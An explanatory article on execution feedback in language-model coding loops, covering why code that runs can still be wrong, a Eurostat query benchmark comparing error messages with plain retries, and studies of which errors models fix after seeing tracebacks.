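# When code runs but the answer is wrong: execution feedback in language-model coding loops

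## What it means for a program to run and to be right

Large language models can write computer programs from instructions in ordinary language. When a user asks for an unemployment rate or a bug fix, the model returns code meant to fetch the number or fix the bug. Unlike most other text a model writes, code can be run to see what happens. In their survey *If LLM Is the Wizard, Then Code Is the Wand*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that code typically comes with its own environment for compiling and running, which supplies feedback automatically. Developers therefore often connect a model to such an environment and let it revise its program until the errors stop.

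Execution success means that a program runs to the end without a syntax, compile or runtime error. Task accuracy is the share of attempts whose result meets the intended task, according to a check hidden from the model. This check is called the oracle, and it may use a reference answer, a set of tests or an expert. A program can run without error and still give a wrong result, because a wrong calculation is usually valid code. Such a result is called a silent error.

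### The repair loop

A repair loop begins with a prompt that describes the task. The model writes a program, and separate software runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do little harm. The software collects the error message, printed output or test results, and adds some of this execution feedback to the prompt, usually with the earlier program. The model then writes a revised version, and the cycle repeats until a stopping rule ends it.

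The stopping rule determines what the loop works towards. *Sci-Mind* (2026), which describes a system for mathematical modelling, uses a common stopping rule. After a runtime failure, the model receives the error trace, its own code and the plan the code should follow. The loop stops when the code first runs successfully or the allowed attempts run out. Neither this rule nor the system's Code Executability score, the share of problems on which the code returned valid output, involves comparing the output with a correct answer. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) used a slightly stricter loop for queries to Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Feedback covered faults in a static check, in the run and in the output format, but never the statistics themselves.

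Coding loops that use execution feedback build on an earlier change in how researchers judged generated code. Researchers had usually measured its similarity to a reference solution, often with BLEU, a machine-translation score that counts overlapping runs of words, although two correct programs can look very different. Some work on pseudocode and on translation between programming languages had already used tests when *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, May 2021) applied them to 10,000 programming problems and found that BLEU was sometimes anticorrelated with correctness. Two months later, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex model and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of them at the first attempt, and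 the BLEU scores of its correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. That August, *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) showed that feedback could help a model solve problems as well as grade its answers, as short hints from a person over four turns raised the share of problems solved from 30% to 65%. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) then replaced the person's hints with execution results and the model's own explanation of its code, both fed back into the prompt.

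Self-debugging ends when the feedback indicates that the program is correct, not merely that it runs without errors, or after ten turns, though most successful repairs took no more than three. Where tests exist, their results can show whether the program is correct. On MBPP, the benchmark of short Python problems from Austin and colleagues, the model was given one of three tests, and the other two were reserved for grading. Feedback from the visible test raised GPT-4's accuracy from 72.8% to 80.6%. About 69% of the successful repairs on MBPP fixed a wrong output, and the rest fixed a runtime error. Spider, a benchmark of database questions, has no tests, so the model had to judge whether its own query was correct. Codex's accuracy stayed at 81.3% with only a correct-or-incorrect judgment as feedback, and rose to 84.1% with an explanation of the query.

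In one of the paper's examples, taken from Spider, the task is to find customers who have both "On Road" and "Shipped" as an order status. The first query returns customers with either status. The second requires a single order to have both statuses, which is impossible, so it returns an empty table. The third, which is correct, lists the customers with each status separately and returns those on both lists. All three queries run without error, so a loop that stopped at the first error-free run would have kept the first query, which is wrong.

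### An average price

Suppose, for example, that a shop's sales file has two rows. The first records one unit sold at a price of 10, and the second records nine units sold at a price of 2 each. The task is to report the average price per unit sold. The shop took 10 + 18 = 28 for 10 units, so the right answer is 28/10 = 2.8.

Suppose the model first writes `sales["prcie"].mean()` in Python. The file has no column with that name, so the program crashes with an error message that includes the misspelt word. The model corrects it to `sales["price"].mean()`. The new program runs and prints 6, which is the average of the two prices, (10 + 2)/2, and ignores how many units sold at each. The repair raises execution success from 0 to 1 but leaves task accuracy at 0. A loop that stops on a clean run stops here, and even if it had retries left, it would have no new error message to add to the next prompt.

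The repair was a sensible response to the error message. The first program already contained the arithmetic mistake, but the crash hid it, and the error about a column name gave no information about it.

### The ladder of signals

Several signals lie between a program that does not parse and one that does what its user meant. Each rules out a class of faults but leaves others possible.

| Signal | What it rules out | What can still be wrong |
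|---|---|---|
| The code parses | Broken grammar, such as an unclosed bracket | Names that do not exist, impossible operations |
| It compiles | Undeclared names and mismatched types, in languages that check for them | Crashes on actual data |
| It runs to the end | Crashes on this input, such as a missing column | Any result at all, including an empty one |
| It prints the required format | Output that a grader cannot read | A wrong number in the right place |
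| It passes the visible tests | Wrong results on the inputs the model could see | Wrong results on other inputs |
| It passes the held-out tests | Wrong results on the graders' inputs | Cases that no test covers |
| It does what was meant | The remaining faults | Nothing, if the oracle is sound |

Python merges the two lowest rungs. As *CodeJudge-Eval* (2024) explains, Python has no separate compilation step but checks syntax before it runs a program, and the competition site Codeforces reports a syntax error as a compilation error. The misspelt column in the shop example passes this check because Python looks the name up only at run time. The corrected program reaches the fourth rung if the task asks for a single number. *MultiAIGCD* (2025), a dataset of generated code, labels this case "incorrect output", meaning that the code finishes without error but its result does not match the expected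 one.

A wrong program can pass a test that doesn't trigger its error. Suppose the visible test has the same two prices, with five units sold at each. The right answer is then 60/10 = 6, and the program prints 6, so it passes. A held-out test with unequal quantities would expose the error. *CodeRL* (2022), a paper on training code models with reinforcement learning, reports considerable gaps between results on example tests and on hidden ones. It attributes the gaps to example tests that are less comprehensive and let wrong programs through.

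Hendrycks and colleagues manually checked the APPS problems with the fewest tests. Of 12 two-test problems that GPT-Neo appeared to solve, 8 were false positives, meaning the program passed both tests but was wrong. With three tests, 1 of 6 was a false positive. They divide the 8 by the nearly 900 two-test problems to get a rate of less than 1%, which is a fair estimate of noise in the benchmark. For judging a program that has just passed two tests, the relevant rate is 8 of 12, because it counts only programs that passed.

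More thorough tests help, but a program can pass them and still be wrong. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) examined model-written versions of 212 changes to open-source projects and found that a high pass rate on a project's test suite did not guarantee correct code. Some patches fixed a fault in one place but missed other places that needed the same fix. In the shop example, even a program that prints 2.8 would be wrong if the file lists returned goods as sales and the owner wanted them left out. A correct program can also fail a test if the test is flawed.

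The ladder can also be used as a reward scale. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) assigns −1 for a compile error, −0.6 for a runtime error, −0.3 for a failed test and +1 when all tests pass. The shop program's reward would rise from −0.6 to −0.3 if a test catches its error. For tasks without tests, the same method gives +1 to anything that compiles, so the program that prints 6 gets the same reward as one that prints 2.8.

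### How often a running program is right

When the program itself is the answer, a program that crashes cannot be right, and a simple identity connects the two measures:

P(right) = P(runs) × P(right given that it runs)

The silent error rate is the share of running programs that are wrong, or 1 minus the last term. The formula needs a further term if a model can give a right answer without a working program. For example, a model that uses code as a scratchpad for a mathematics problem may still write the right answer in its text after its program crashes.

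In *CausalVerify*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) report counts for the terms in the identity. They gave each of seven models 100 synthetic datasets and asked for a program in R, a statistical language, to estimate a causal effect. Each model had one attempt per dataset and could not repair its program. An estimate counted as right if it was within 50% of a reference estimate from the same data.

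| Model | Ran, of 100 | Right, of 100 | Silent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 94 | 88 | 6.4% |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 62 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 72 | 5.3% |
| Sonnet | 51 | 50 | 2.0% |
| o3 | 50 | 46 | 8.0% |
| Kimi | 45 | 10 | 77.8% |
| Gemini | 32 | 32 | 0% |
| All seven | 426 of 700 | 360 of 700 | 15.5% |

Across all the models, 60.9% of programs ran and 84.5% of those were right, giving a task accuracy of 51.4%. Sonnet and Kimi got similar numbers of programs to run, but Sonnet was right five times as often. Execution success can still be used to compare models roughly, since the rankings by programs that ran and by programs that were right agree fairly well (Kendall's tau is 0.81, where 1 means identical orders). Gemini ranked low in large part because the set-up limited output length, which cut off 55 of its 100 responses.

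The 15.5% silent-error rate depends on the oracle. With a tolerance of 10% instead of 50%, it becomes 27.2%. In 26 of the 66 silent errors, the grader found no estimate in the output. Necula reserves the term for output in a valid format and would presumably exclude those cases, which would make the rate 40 of 400, or 10%. Zhang and colleagues also disclose that they revised the scoring after generating most of the outputs, and that the rate fell from 56.1% to 15.5% as they did so. The models ranked in the same order by right answers under the first and last scorers.

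The silent error rate is the chance that a program that has just run is wrong. The figures below give a different measure, the share of wrong programs that run. *CodeTD* (2026), on detecting faulty code before it runs, reports that logical errors make up about 78% of incorrect code from modern code models and that syntax errors are rare. In the causal analyses the corresponding share is far lower, at 66 of 340 wrong attempts (19%), because so many programs there failed to run.

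In these tasks, a program must run to be right, but a program that runs can still be wrong. A clean run raises the probability that the program is right from P(right) to P(right) divided by P(runs), which in the causal analyses is an increase from 51.4% to 84.5%. If nearly every program runs, the probability barely changes. A loop that repairs programs until they run has this effect, so a clean run at the end of the loop is weaker evidence than one on a first attempt.

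The loop's effect on accuracy depends on how many of the programs it rescues from failing to run are right. Zhang and colleagues came across one extreme by accident, when they ran programs written by the open model Qwen3 in an environment that lacked some routine R packages. Only 17 of 100 ran, and 16 of those were right. After they installed the packages, 35 of the same programs ran and 34 were right, so all 18 rescued programs were right. In the shop example, at the opposite extreme, the rescued program is wrong. If some rescued programs are right, but a smaller share than among those that ran unaided, accuracy and the silent error rate both rise.

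Repair by a model probably falls somewhere between. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the model revise each failed analysis once. The model received the error message if the analysis had crashed, and otherwise only a statement that the estimates fell outside the accepted range. Each analysis covered 20 datasets. The revision produced at least one right estimate in 22.9% of the analyses that had crashed, compared with 7.1% of those that had run but got every dataset wrong.

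## Eurostat queries: error messages against plain retries

In the causal-effect experiment, a model that revised a crashed analysis had both an error message and another attempt, and either could explain an improvement. A language model usually writes a different program each time it gets the same prompt, so it can succeed on a second attempt without using any information from the first. To measure the message's effect, an experiment needs a comparison group that gets as many attempts but no message. Necula's benchmark of Eurostat queries includes such a group.

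### The queries and the four conditions

The benchmark has 30 questions in English, drawn from seven Eurostat datasets on subjects such as population, prices and energy. Typical questions ask for the gap between female and male unemployment, or for household consumption as a share of GDP. Every question names its dataset, so the model does not have to search for one. Seven questions ask for a single published figure and two for a short series or a rate. Another 17 require a calculation or a ranking, and the remaining four depend on choosing the right statistical concept.

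A Eurostat dataset has several dimensions, such as country, year, sex and unit, and a program must filter each of them with the right code. The service returns the values as one long list, in which a value's position shows what it refers to. Suppose a table covers two sexes and three years. Counting from zero, the value for sex *i* and year *j* is at position 3*i* + *j*, so the first year for the second sex is at position 3. A program that multiplies *i* by 2 instead of 3 reads position 2, which holds the third year for the first sex. The program runs without an error but returns a real statistic for the wrong sex and year.

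Necula compared four conditions:

| Condition | What the model receives | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A | The question, the dataset's name and the required output format | 1 |
| B | The same, plus a metadata card | 1 |
| C | The same as B, plus error messages after a failed attempt | Up to 3 |
| D | The same as B, with the original prompt sent again after a failed attempt | Up to 3 |

The metadata card lists the dataset's dimensions, their codes and the meaning of its units, but not the answer. In C and D, an attempt fails if a static checker rejects the code, the program crashes or its output has the wrong format. The messages in C describe only these faults. In D, the prompt contains no message, earlier program or other sign that an attempt failed.

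Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the programs in Python. Necula disabled its thinking, the reasoning it otherwise produces before an answer. Anthropic's page on the model lists thinking as on by default, so the results describe an unusual and probably weaker setting. The model doesn't allow changes to temperature, which controls how random its output is, so Necula left it at the default. At that setting, the same prompt can produce different programs, as condition D requires. Necula ran each question three times under each condition, in random order, for a total of 360 runs, or 90 per condition.

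An answer counted as exactly correct only if it met six requirements: the program ran and printed valid output, and the dataset, the filters, the shape of the result (a ranking or a single number, for example), the values and the unit were all right. The reference answers came from copies of the datasets that Necula saved on 31 August 2026. Because the programs queried the live service, she also checked the live figures against the saved ones, and they matched for all 30 questions.

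### What ran and what was right

| Condition | Ran, of 90 | Right, of 90 | Silent error rate | Mean attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: question only | 71 | 25 | 64.8% | 1.00 |
| B: plus metadata | 69 | 46 | 33.3% | 1.00 |
| C: plus error messages | 90 | 69 | 23.3% | 1.23 |
| D: plus plain retries | 87 | 69 | 20.7% | 1.19 |

The metadata card raised accuracy by 23.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 37.8), while execution success barely changed. Execution success alone would have made the model look slightly better without the card. On the four questions about choosing a concept, the model got 0 of 12 runs right without the card and 5 of 12 with it.

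For condition B, the identity that connects execution success and accuracy reads:

46/90 = 69/90 × 46/69, or 51.1% = 76.7% × 66.7%

Of B's 90 runs, 21 therefore failed because the program did not execute, and 23 because it executed but gave a wrong answer. A loop that reacts only to execution failures can recover some of the 21 but none of the 23. If all 21 programs had eventually executed, and had been right as often as those that executed unaided, B would have gained 14 right answers, for a total of 60.

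Necula sorted the outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No usable response from the model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rejected by the static checker | 0 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Crashed or printed invalid output | 19 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran, but with the wrong filters | 39 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Ran, but the result had the wrong shape | 4 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Ran, but the values were wrong | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
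| Ran, but the unit was wrong | 2 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Ran and was right | 25 | 46 | 69 | 69 |

The card worked mainly by preventing wrong filters, which fell from 39 to 4. Each wrong answer appears only under the first requirement it failed, so an answer with the wrong filters and the wrong unit counts as a filter error. Some of the unit and shape errors in B may therefore be faults that wrong filters had hidden in A.

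In B, 21 programs did not run. The static checker rejected 15 of them for importing `sys`, a standard Python module that gives a program access to the interpreter. The checker restricts imports because the code comes from an untrusted source, and the rule is unrelated to the questions about unemployment or prices. Necula acknowledges that counting these rejections as failures attributes part of the difference between conditions to the test set-up. If two thirds of the 15 programs were otherwise right, B would have had 56 right answers instead of 46, without any retries.

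### How much the retries added

Conditions C and D each had 23 more right answers than B, a gain of 25.6 percentage points. Retries cannot account for all of this gain, because even if all 21 of B's failed runs had turned into right answers, B would have reached 67, compared with 69 for C and D.

The rest of the gain came from first attempts. In C, 20 runs needed a repair. All 20 eventually produced a program that executed, and 14 gave the right answer. In D, the software requested a new program in 15 runs, of which 13 eventually produced one that executed and 10 gave the right answer. Only a failed attempt triggers a retry, so every other right answer was right on the first attempt.

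| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran at the first attempt | 69 | 70 | 74 |
| Right at the first attempt | 46 | 55 | 59 |
| Right after a retry | none allowed | 14 | 10 |
| Right in total | 46 | 69 | 69 |

The model received the same prompt for the first attempt in all three conditions, so the differences between 46, 55 and 59 right answers are presumably luck. A chi-squared test that treats the 270 first attempts as independent gives a p-value of about 0.13, so a spread of this size is not remarkable. But it means that retries deserve less credit for the 23 extra right answers in each of C and D, because 9 of them in C and 13 in D were there before any retry. Retries added 15.6 percentage points to the first-attempt score in C and 11.1 in D.

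B's low count also means the benchmark may understate the value of the metadata card. Across B, C and D, 160 of 270 first attempts (59.3%) were right, which is 31.5 points above the 27.8% the model achieved without the card. Necula reports a gain of 23.3 points.

Both loops accepted every program that ran at the first attempt, including 15 in C and 15 in D that were wrong. The repaired programs in C were wrong somewhat more often (6 of 20) than those that ran at the first attempt (15 of 70). Repair therefore raised C's silent error rate slightly, from 21.4% to 23.3%, while raising its accuracy from 61.1% to 76.7%.

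### What the error messages added

Necula concludes that the error messages contributed nothing beyond the retries that came with them. The evidence for this is weaker than the identical totals of 69 suggest, because the match is partly a coincidence. D had four more right answers than C at the first attempt, before the two conditions differed, and C then gained four more than D from retries.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy between C and D runs from −12.2 to 13.3 points. Necula accepts that the messages may have a small effect but argues that the data rule out one large enough to matter in practice. That claim is too strong, because the interval includes an effect of 10 points, which would mean nine more right answers in every 90.

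The comparison of totals could hardly have detected the effect of even a perfect error message. C needed repairs in 20 runs. At D's success rate of two in three, about 13 of these would have ended in a right answer without any message. Messages that led to a right answer in all 20 would have added only about seven more, or 7 points, which is well inside the interval. The runs that reached a retry are more informative, because the model received different information only in those runs. Of these, 70% ended in a right answer with messages and 67% without. These results are consistent with the messages having little effect, but with 20 runs with messages and 15 without, the difference is uncertain by roughly 30 points in either direction.

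Condition D also used execution, although the model never saw the results. The software ran each program and requested another only if that program failed. Without running the programs, it would have had no basis for discarding one and keeping the next, and a random choice among three drafts would be right no more often than a single draft. So the result suggests that knowing *whether* a program failed may be enough to get most of the benefit of a retry, not that running the program is pointless.

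If the first attempts in C and D failed for the same reasons as in B, most retries only had to avoid importing `sys`. A fresh draft often does so by chance, and a message that names the import should be enough for the model to remove it. After the retries, C had no rejected programs left and D had two. Error messages showed a possible advantage only in the number of programs that ran, 90 in C and 87 in D, though the interval for that difference just touches zero. A message about an import doesn't help the model choose between percentages and percentage points.

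### Equal retry budgets in other experiments

Other researchers have made the same comparison on tasks where feedback carries more information. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave small versions of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder up to eight retries on each of 378 short Python problems. Some retries repeated the original prompt. Others added the failed program and, as a placebo, a bare notice that it was wrong. A third group replaced the notice with the failing input, the expected value and the value the program returned. A fourth group also asked the model to explain the fault before rewriting the code. The table gives the share of problems solved, by model size in billions of parameters.

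| Model size | Original prompt only | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test output | Test output and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

For the smallest model, retries with test output scored 6.1 points lower than plain retries. The test output seems to help a great deal when compared with a single attempt, which solved 56.6% of the problems. The difference between real test output and the placebo was not statistically significant at any model size, even though the output came from the tests that graded the program.

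Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, the tendency of a model to make small edits to a program it has just seen. When the prompt included the failed program, 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% when it did not. The loss from showing the failed program with the notice was smaller for models with better first attempts. It was 13.8 points for a version of DeepSeek-Coder that solved 20.1% of problems at the first attempt, and 1.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which solved 70.9%. In the Eurostat benchmark, D withheld both the failed program and the message. If the model in C edited its old program, the message could have helped while the old program did harm, and comparing C with D would show only the net effect. Claude Sonnet 5 is far stronger than any of Verma's models, so the harm was probably small.

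İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, found some value in the content of feedback. He used even smaller models and kept only the 290 combinations of model and problem where eight earlier samples had all failed. Each kind of retry had four attempts. Plain retries solved 26 of the 290, while retries that showed only the failed program solved 8. Adding facts from the failed tests raised the 8 to 26, but adding generic bullet points in the same layout raised it only to 11. The facts therefore made up for the harm of showing the failed program, but did no better than leaving the program out. İşcan warns that the tie at 26 does not show that the two methods are equivalent. In a small separate sample, generic bullet points did better than facts.

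Information can help a model fix its code even when it doesn't come from the failure. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, had a model write programs for a simulated robot arm and collected 252 failed first attempts at lifting or stacking cubes. With plain retries, the model recovered 68.3% of these within five further attempts. Short instructions matched to the failure, such as to grasp the object at its centre, raised this to 85.3%. But the model recovered 86.1% with instructions meant for a different kind of failure, and the same share with one fixed set of instructions for each task. The interval for the effect of matching is −6.3 to 4.8 points, so a modest benefit remains possible.

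In a separate test on 700 new scenes, Aphale and Singh gave the model the fixed instructions from the start. The success rate of first attempts rose from 19.3% to 36.9%, although the wording of the prompt also changed. Like the Eurostat metadata card, the instructions gave the model information about the task that it otherwise tended to get wrong, and it could use them without failing first. The instructions can also be wrong for a task. When the robot had to grasp a nut by its rim, the advice to grasp the centre reduced recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%.

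*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. It compared five attempts with error messages against five independent attempts on the 164 HumanEval problems.

| Model | With error messages | Independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Error messages did worse than fresh attempts for the weakest model and as well or better for the other three. They also used about half as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) for the two largest models. This fits Verma's finding that seeing a failed program harms better models less. However, the advantages were small, at four problems for Llama 3.3 70B and six for Scout. Arimbur also set the temperature to zero for repairs and 0.8 for independent attempts, so the comparison does not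 isolate the effect of the messages. The messages came from the same tests that graded the final program, so a failed test could reveal the expected result.

Feedback looks more useful when it explains how a result falls short of its goal. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) asked models to write rules that guide an agent across a grid where its moves sometimes slip sideways. The feedback came from a model checker, a program that calculates how likely the rules are to meet each requirement. One set of rules had a 0.187 probability of avoiding a moving obstacle, below the required 0.7. The feedback identified a position where runs often went wrong, the rule that applied there and the risk of each available move. The model then added a condition to that rule to exclude risky moves. Arya and colleagues report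 that models produced rules that passed the checker on more grids with this feedback than with independent restarts.

These rules were valid from the start but did not achieve their purpose, so the feedback addressed what the Eurostat benchmark would count as a silent error. This feedback was possible because the researchers had written the requirements in a form that software could check. The messages in condition C were not based on such a specification. An equivalent message would have had to state that the model had used the wrong unit or population.

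### The missing key name

Necula had already run conditions A, B and C on 1 September 2026, one day before the experiment described so far. The instructions for that first run listed six named fields for each program to print but left out two details that the grader required: that each entry in a ranking should store its country or category under the name "code", and whether the unit should be a Eurostat code or a written label. Many programs reasonably stored Romania under "geo", Eurostat's name for the country dimension, and the grader marked their rankings wrong even when the order and figures were right.

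| Condition | Right under the incomplete instructions | Right under the full instructions |
|---|---|---|
| A: question only | 23 of 90 | 25 of 90 |
| B: plus metadata | 40 of 90 | 46 of 90 |
| C: plus error messages | 48 of 90 | 69 of 90 |

Necula calculates that the missing details understated condition C's score by 23.4 points. She checked this by rescoring the old outputs with a rule that accepted any name for the ranking field, which raised C from 53.3% to 74.4%. The missing field name alone therefore accounted for 19 of C's 42 apparent errors. The repair loop could not correct them because its format check accepted the output and gave the model no error message.

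The omission also affected the conclusion about repair. In the first run, C's lead over B was not statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.22). It became significant after the rescoring (p = 0.02), and the evidence was stronger in the second run (p = 0.001). C was ahead of B in both runs and only the significance changed, although Necula writes at one point that the faulty grading reversed the sign of a conclusion. The size of the lead is uncertain. B's prompt received the same correction as C's, but B gained only six right answers while C gained 21, which is further reason to suspect that B's count was unusually low in the second run.

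Necula cautions that the two runs took place on consecutive days and that she randomised the order of questions and conditions only in the second. She also notes that the benchmark tests one model and that its three repetitions do not turn 30 questions into 90 independent ones. Another limitation she gives is that the benchmark always names the dataset, whereas someone using such a system in practice may not know which one to ask for. Repeating the experiment on the model's successor would require a small change. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* states that the newer model returns an error if a request disables thinking as Necula did. The closest setting still prevents the model from thinking before it responds.

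## Which mistakes a model fixes when it sees an error message

In the Eurostat experiment, error messages had no measurable advantage over plain retries, but most of the messages were probably about a forbidden import. Messages about other faults can give a model much more or much less information.

When a Python program crashes, the interpreter prints a traceback, which lists the function calls in progress and ends with the line that failed, the type of error and a short description. For the misspelt column in the shop example, the traceback shows the line that contains the word and ends with `KeyError: 'prcie'`, so the model only has to correct one word in a known place.

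The corrected program prints 6 instead of 2.8. A test that catches this shows at most the expected and actual values. Many faults could produce the 6, such as a wrong column, a missing row or a wrong formula, and the test doesn't show which one did. To find the cause, the model has to work out again what the program should do. Without a test, the model sees only the 6, which is a plausible price.

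Many crashes fall between these cases. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, give the example of a Java program that fills in a table. At step *i* it reads entry *i* − 2, so at step 1 it tries to read entry −1 and crashes. The error message includes the line and the invalid index, but the right repair depends on what the first entries of the table should contain, which can be determined only from the problem statement. Skipping the lookup at step 1 would stop the crash but could still leave the table wrong.

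### Fix rates by type of error

*Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) measured how often small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, repaired each type of error. One model wrote a program, and software ran it against the benchmark's own tests. If the program failed, the same model or another one received the problem, the program and the traceback. The loop ended when the tests passed or after three revisions. With this loop, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) solved 57.3% of the HumanEval problems, up from 46.7% with a single attempt, and 67.0% of 427 MBPP problems, up from 59.9%. These figures are averages over five runs.

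| Error in the failed program | Fixed, HumanEval | Fixed, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| SyntaxError: broken grammar | 100% | 40% |
| NameError: a name that does not exist | 50–67% | 25–55% |
| TypeError: an operation on the wrong type of value | 33–67% | 22–67% |
| AssertionError: a wrong answer in a test | 4–24% | 7–35% |

The ranges cover different combinations of models. McAndrews warns that syntax errors were rare, so the 100% may come from very few cases. On MBPP the ranges for name errors and wrong answers overlap, so the pattern is clearer on HumanEval. The tests in both benchmarks are plain Python `assert` statements. When one fails, the traceback shows the failed comparison but not the value the program returned, so the models had even less information than "expected 2.8, got 6" would give them.

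McAndrews credits the execution feedback for the improvement, but he compares the loop only with a single attempt. In Verma's experiment, plain retries gave a model of similar size a large gain. A fresh draft probably also repeats a misspelt name less often than a misunderstanding of the problem. Some of the difference between the rows may therefore come from retrying rather than from the traceback.

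Another of his results fits this suspicion. When a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote the first drafts and Llama revised them, the pair solved 57.1% of HumanEval, almost exactly the share Llama solved when it did both. The source of the draft would matter this little if Llama often solved the problem anew. A precise error message is also not always enough. Every combination of models failed on the same seven HumanEval problems. Five of them ended in wrong answers, but in the other two every model kept using the same non-existent name, even though the traceback identified it each time.

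### When to stop revising

Revising a program that already passes its tests can break it and can't improve its test results. McAndrews measured how often revision breaks such programs by making the models revise every program three times, regardless of the test results. The table shows single runs on the 164 HumanEval problems. The net change is the number of newly fixed programs minus the number of newly broken ones.

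| Writer and reviser | Right at first | Of these, broken by forced revision | Net change in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Right after 3 rounds if the loop stops on a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, both roles | 76 | 33 (43%) | −7, −9, −13 | 93 |
| Qwen 1.5B, then Llama 3B | 69 | 43 (62%) | −6, −7, −22 | 99 |
| Qwen Coder 3B, both roles | 132 | 19 (14%) | −7, −10, 0 | 136 |

Forced revision broke more programs than it fixed in every round but one. With early stopping, the number of solved problems rose, mostly in the first round, when Llama solved 14 of its 17 extra problems.

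The rise with early stopping is partly a result of the setup, because the same tests stop the loop and grade the program, so a program that passes can never get worse. In practice, users rarely have the grader's tests. Without them, a loop that stops at the first run without an error message never revises a program that runs but gives the wrong answer, while a loop that continues revises correct programs as well as wrong ones.

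A short calculation shows when that would pay. Let *r* be the share of running programs that are right, *b* the chance that a revision breaks a right program and *f* the chance that it fixes a wrong one. Revising all of them changes the share that is right by

*f*(1 − *r*) − *br*

which is positive only if *r* < *f*/(*f* + *b*). For Llama in both roles, *b* was 0.43. The highest fix rate for wrong answers on HumanEval was 0.24, which puts the threshold at 0.24/0.67, or about 36%. If more than 36% of the running programs were already right, revising them all would do net harm. For the Qwen Coder model, which broke far fewer programs, the threshold would be about 63%. Both thresholds are probably too generous, because the fix rate of 0.24 comes from models that saw a failed test.

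### Compile failures and crashes

Small models writing short Python functions could be a special case. *Unreliable in Practice?* builds on a larger benchmark by the same researchers, *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), which covers 1,651 competition problems in five programming languages. Six models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote five programs for each problem and could revise each one twice. After a compile or runtime error, the model received the error message. After a wrong output, it received only a notice that the program had failed the tests, without the input or the expected and actual outputs.

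On average, feedback raised the share of programs that passed every test by 5 percentage points. The table shows how the outcomes of individual test runs changed, in percentage points.

| Language | Passed | Wrong output | Timed out | Runtime error | Did not compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | +6 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −4 |
| C++ | +6 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −5 |
| Java | +4 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Python | +4 | +1 | −3 | −2 | 0 |
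| Rust | +7 | +3 | −1 | −1 | −8 |

Most of the gain in C, C++ and Rust came from fixing programs that had failed to compile. Rust, which has the strictest compiler of the five languages and detailed error messages, gained the most. Python programs almost never failed at this stage, and their gain came from fewer timeouts and crashes.

Wrong outputs did not become rarer in any language after feedback, although they were the most common failure for most models. Before any feedback, GPT-4.1-mini's Python programs gave a wrong output in 23% of test runs and crashed in only 2%. The models may still have corrected some wrong outputs, because programs that now compiled but failed the tests would have added new ones to the count. As with McAndrews, the comparison is only with a single attempt.

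*Unreliable in Practice?* tracks individual errors as C, C++, Java and Rust programs are revised. The study covers 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed, though not all of them went through a repair loop. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the errors by cause, and its labels exactly matched human experts' labels for 81% to 91% of a sample, depending on the language and the kind of error.

| Compile error in the first program | Error remained | Error gone, tests still failed | Passed all tests |
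|---|---|---|---|
| Uninitialised variable | 21.8% | 62.8% | 15.4% |
| Missing public class (Java) | 2.2% | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Missing import | 19.6% | 68.0% | 12.4% |
| Incompatible types | 33.7% | 58.5% | 7.8% |
| Undeclared variable | 23.6% | 71.0% | 5.3% |

Nogueira and colleagues conclude that feedback "reliably" resolves errors such as missing imports. The word is fair for removing the error, which disappeared in about 80% of cases, but not for producing a working program, since only 12.4% passed their tests. About 15% of the programs that no longer had the error were correct.

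Models fix undeclared variables and incompatible types less often than missing imports, and one explanation is the kind of edit each error needs. A model can add an import without reading the rest of the program, but to declare a missing variable, it has to know what the variable should hold and how later lines use it.

The undeclared variable, the hardest error to fix in this table, is close to Python's NameError, which was among the easiest in McAndrews's experiment. The two studies differ in the length and difficulty of their problems. Python also reports many missing imports as name errors, so McAndrews's category includes some of the easiest repairs. An error's name is therefore a poor guide to how often a model fixes it, which depends heavily on what else is wrong with the program.

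Crashes were harder to repair than compile errors. Depending on the type of crash, 3.6% to 9.9% of the crashing programs ended up passing all their tests, compared with 5.3% to 15.4% of the programs with compile errors. Another 62.5% to 75.3% of the crashing programs still crashed or no longer compiled. The remaining 20.1% to 33.9% ran but gave a wrong output, so crashes became silent errors several times as often as they became right answers.

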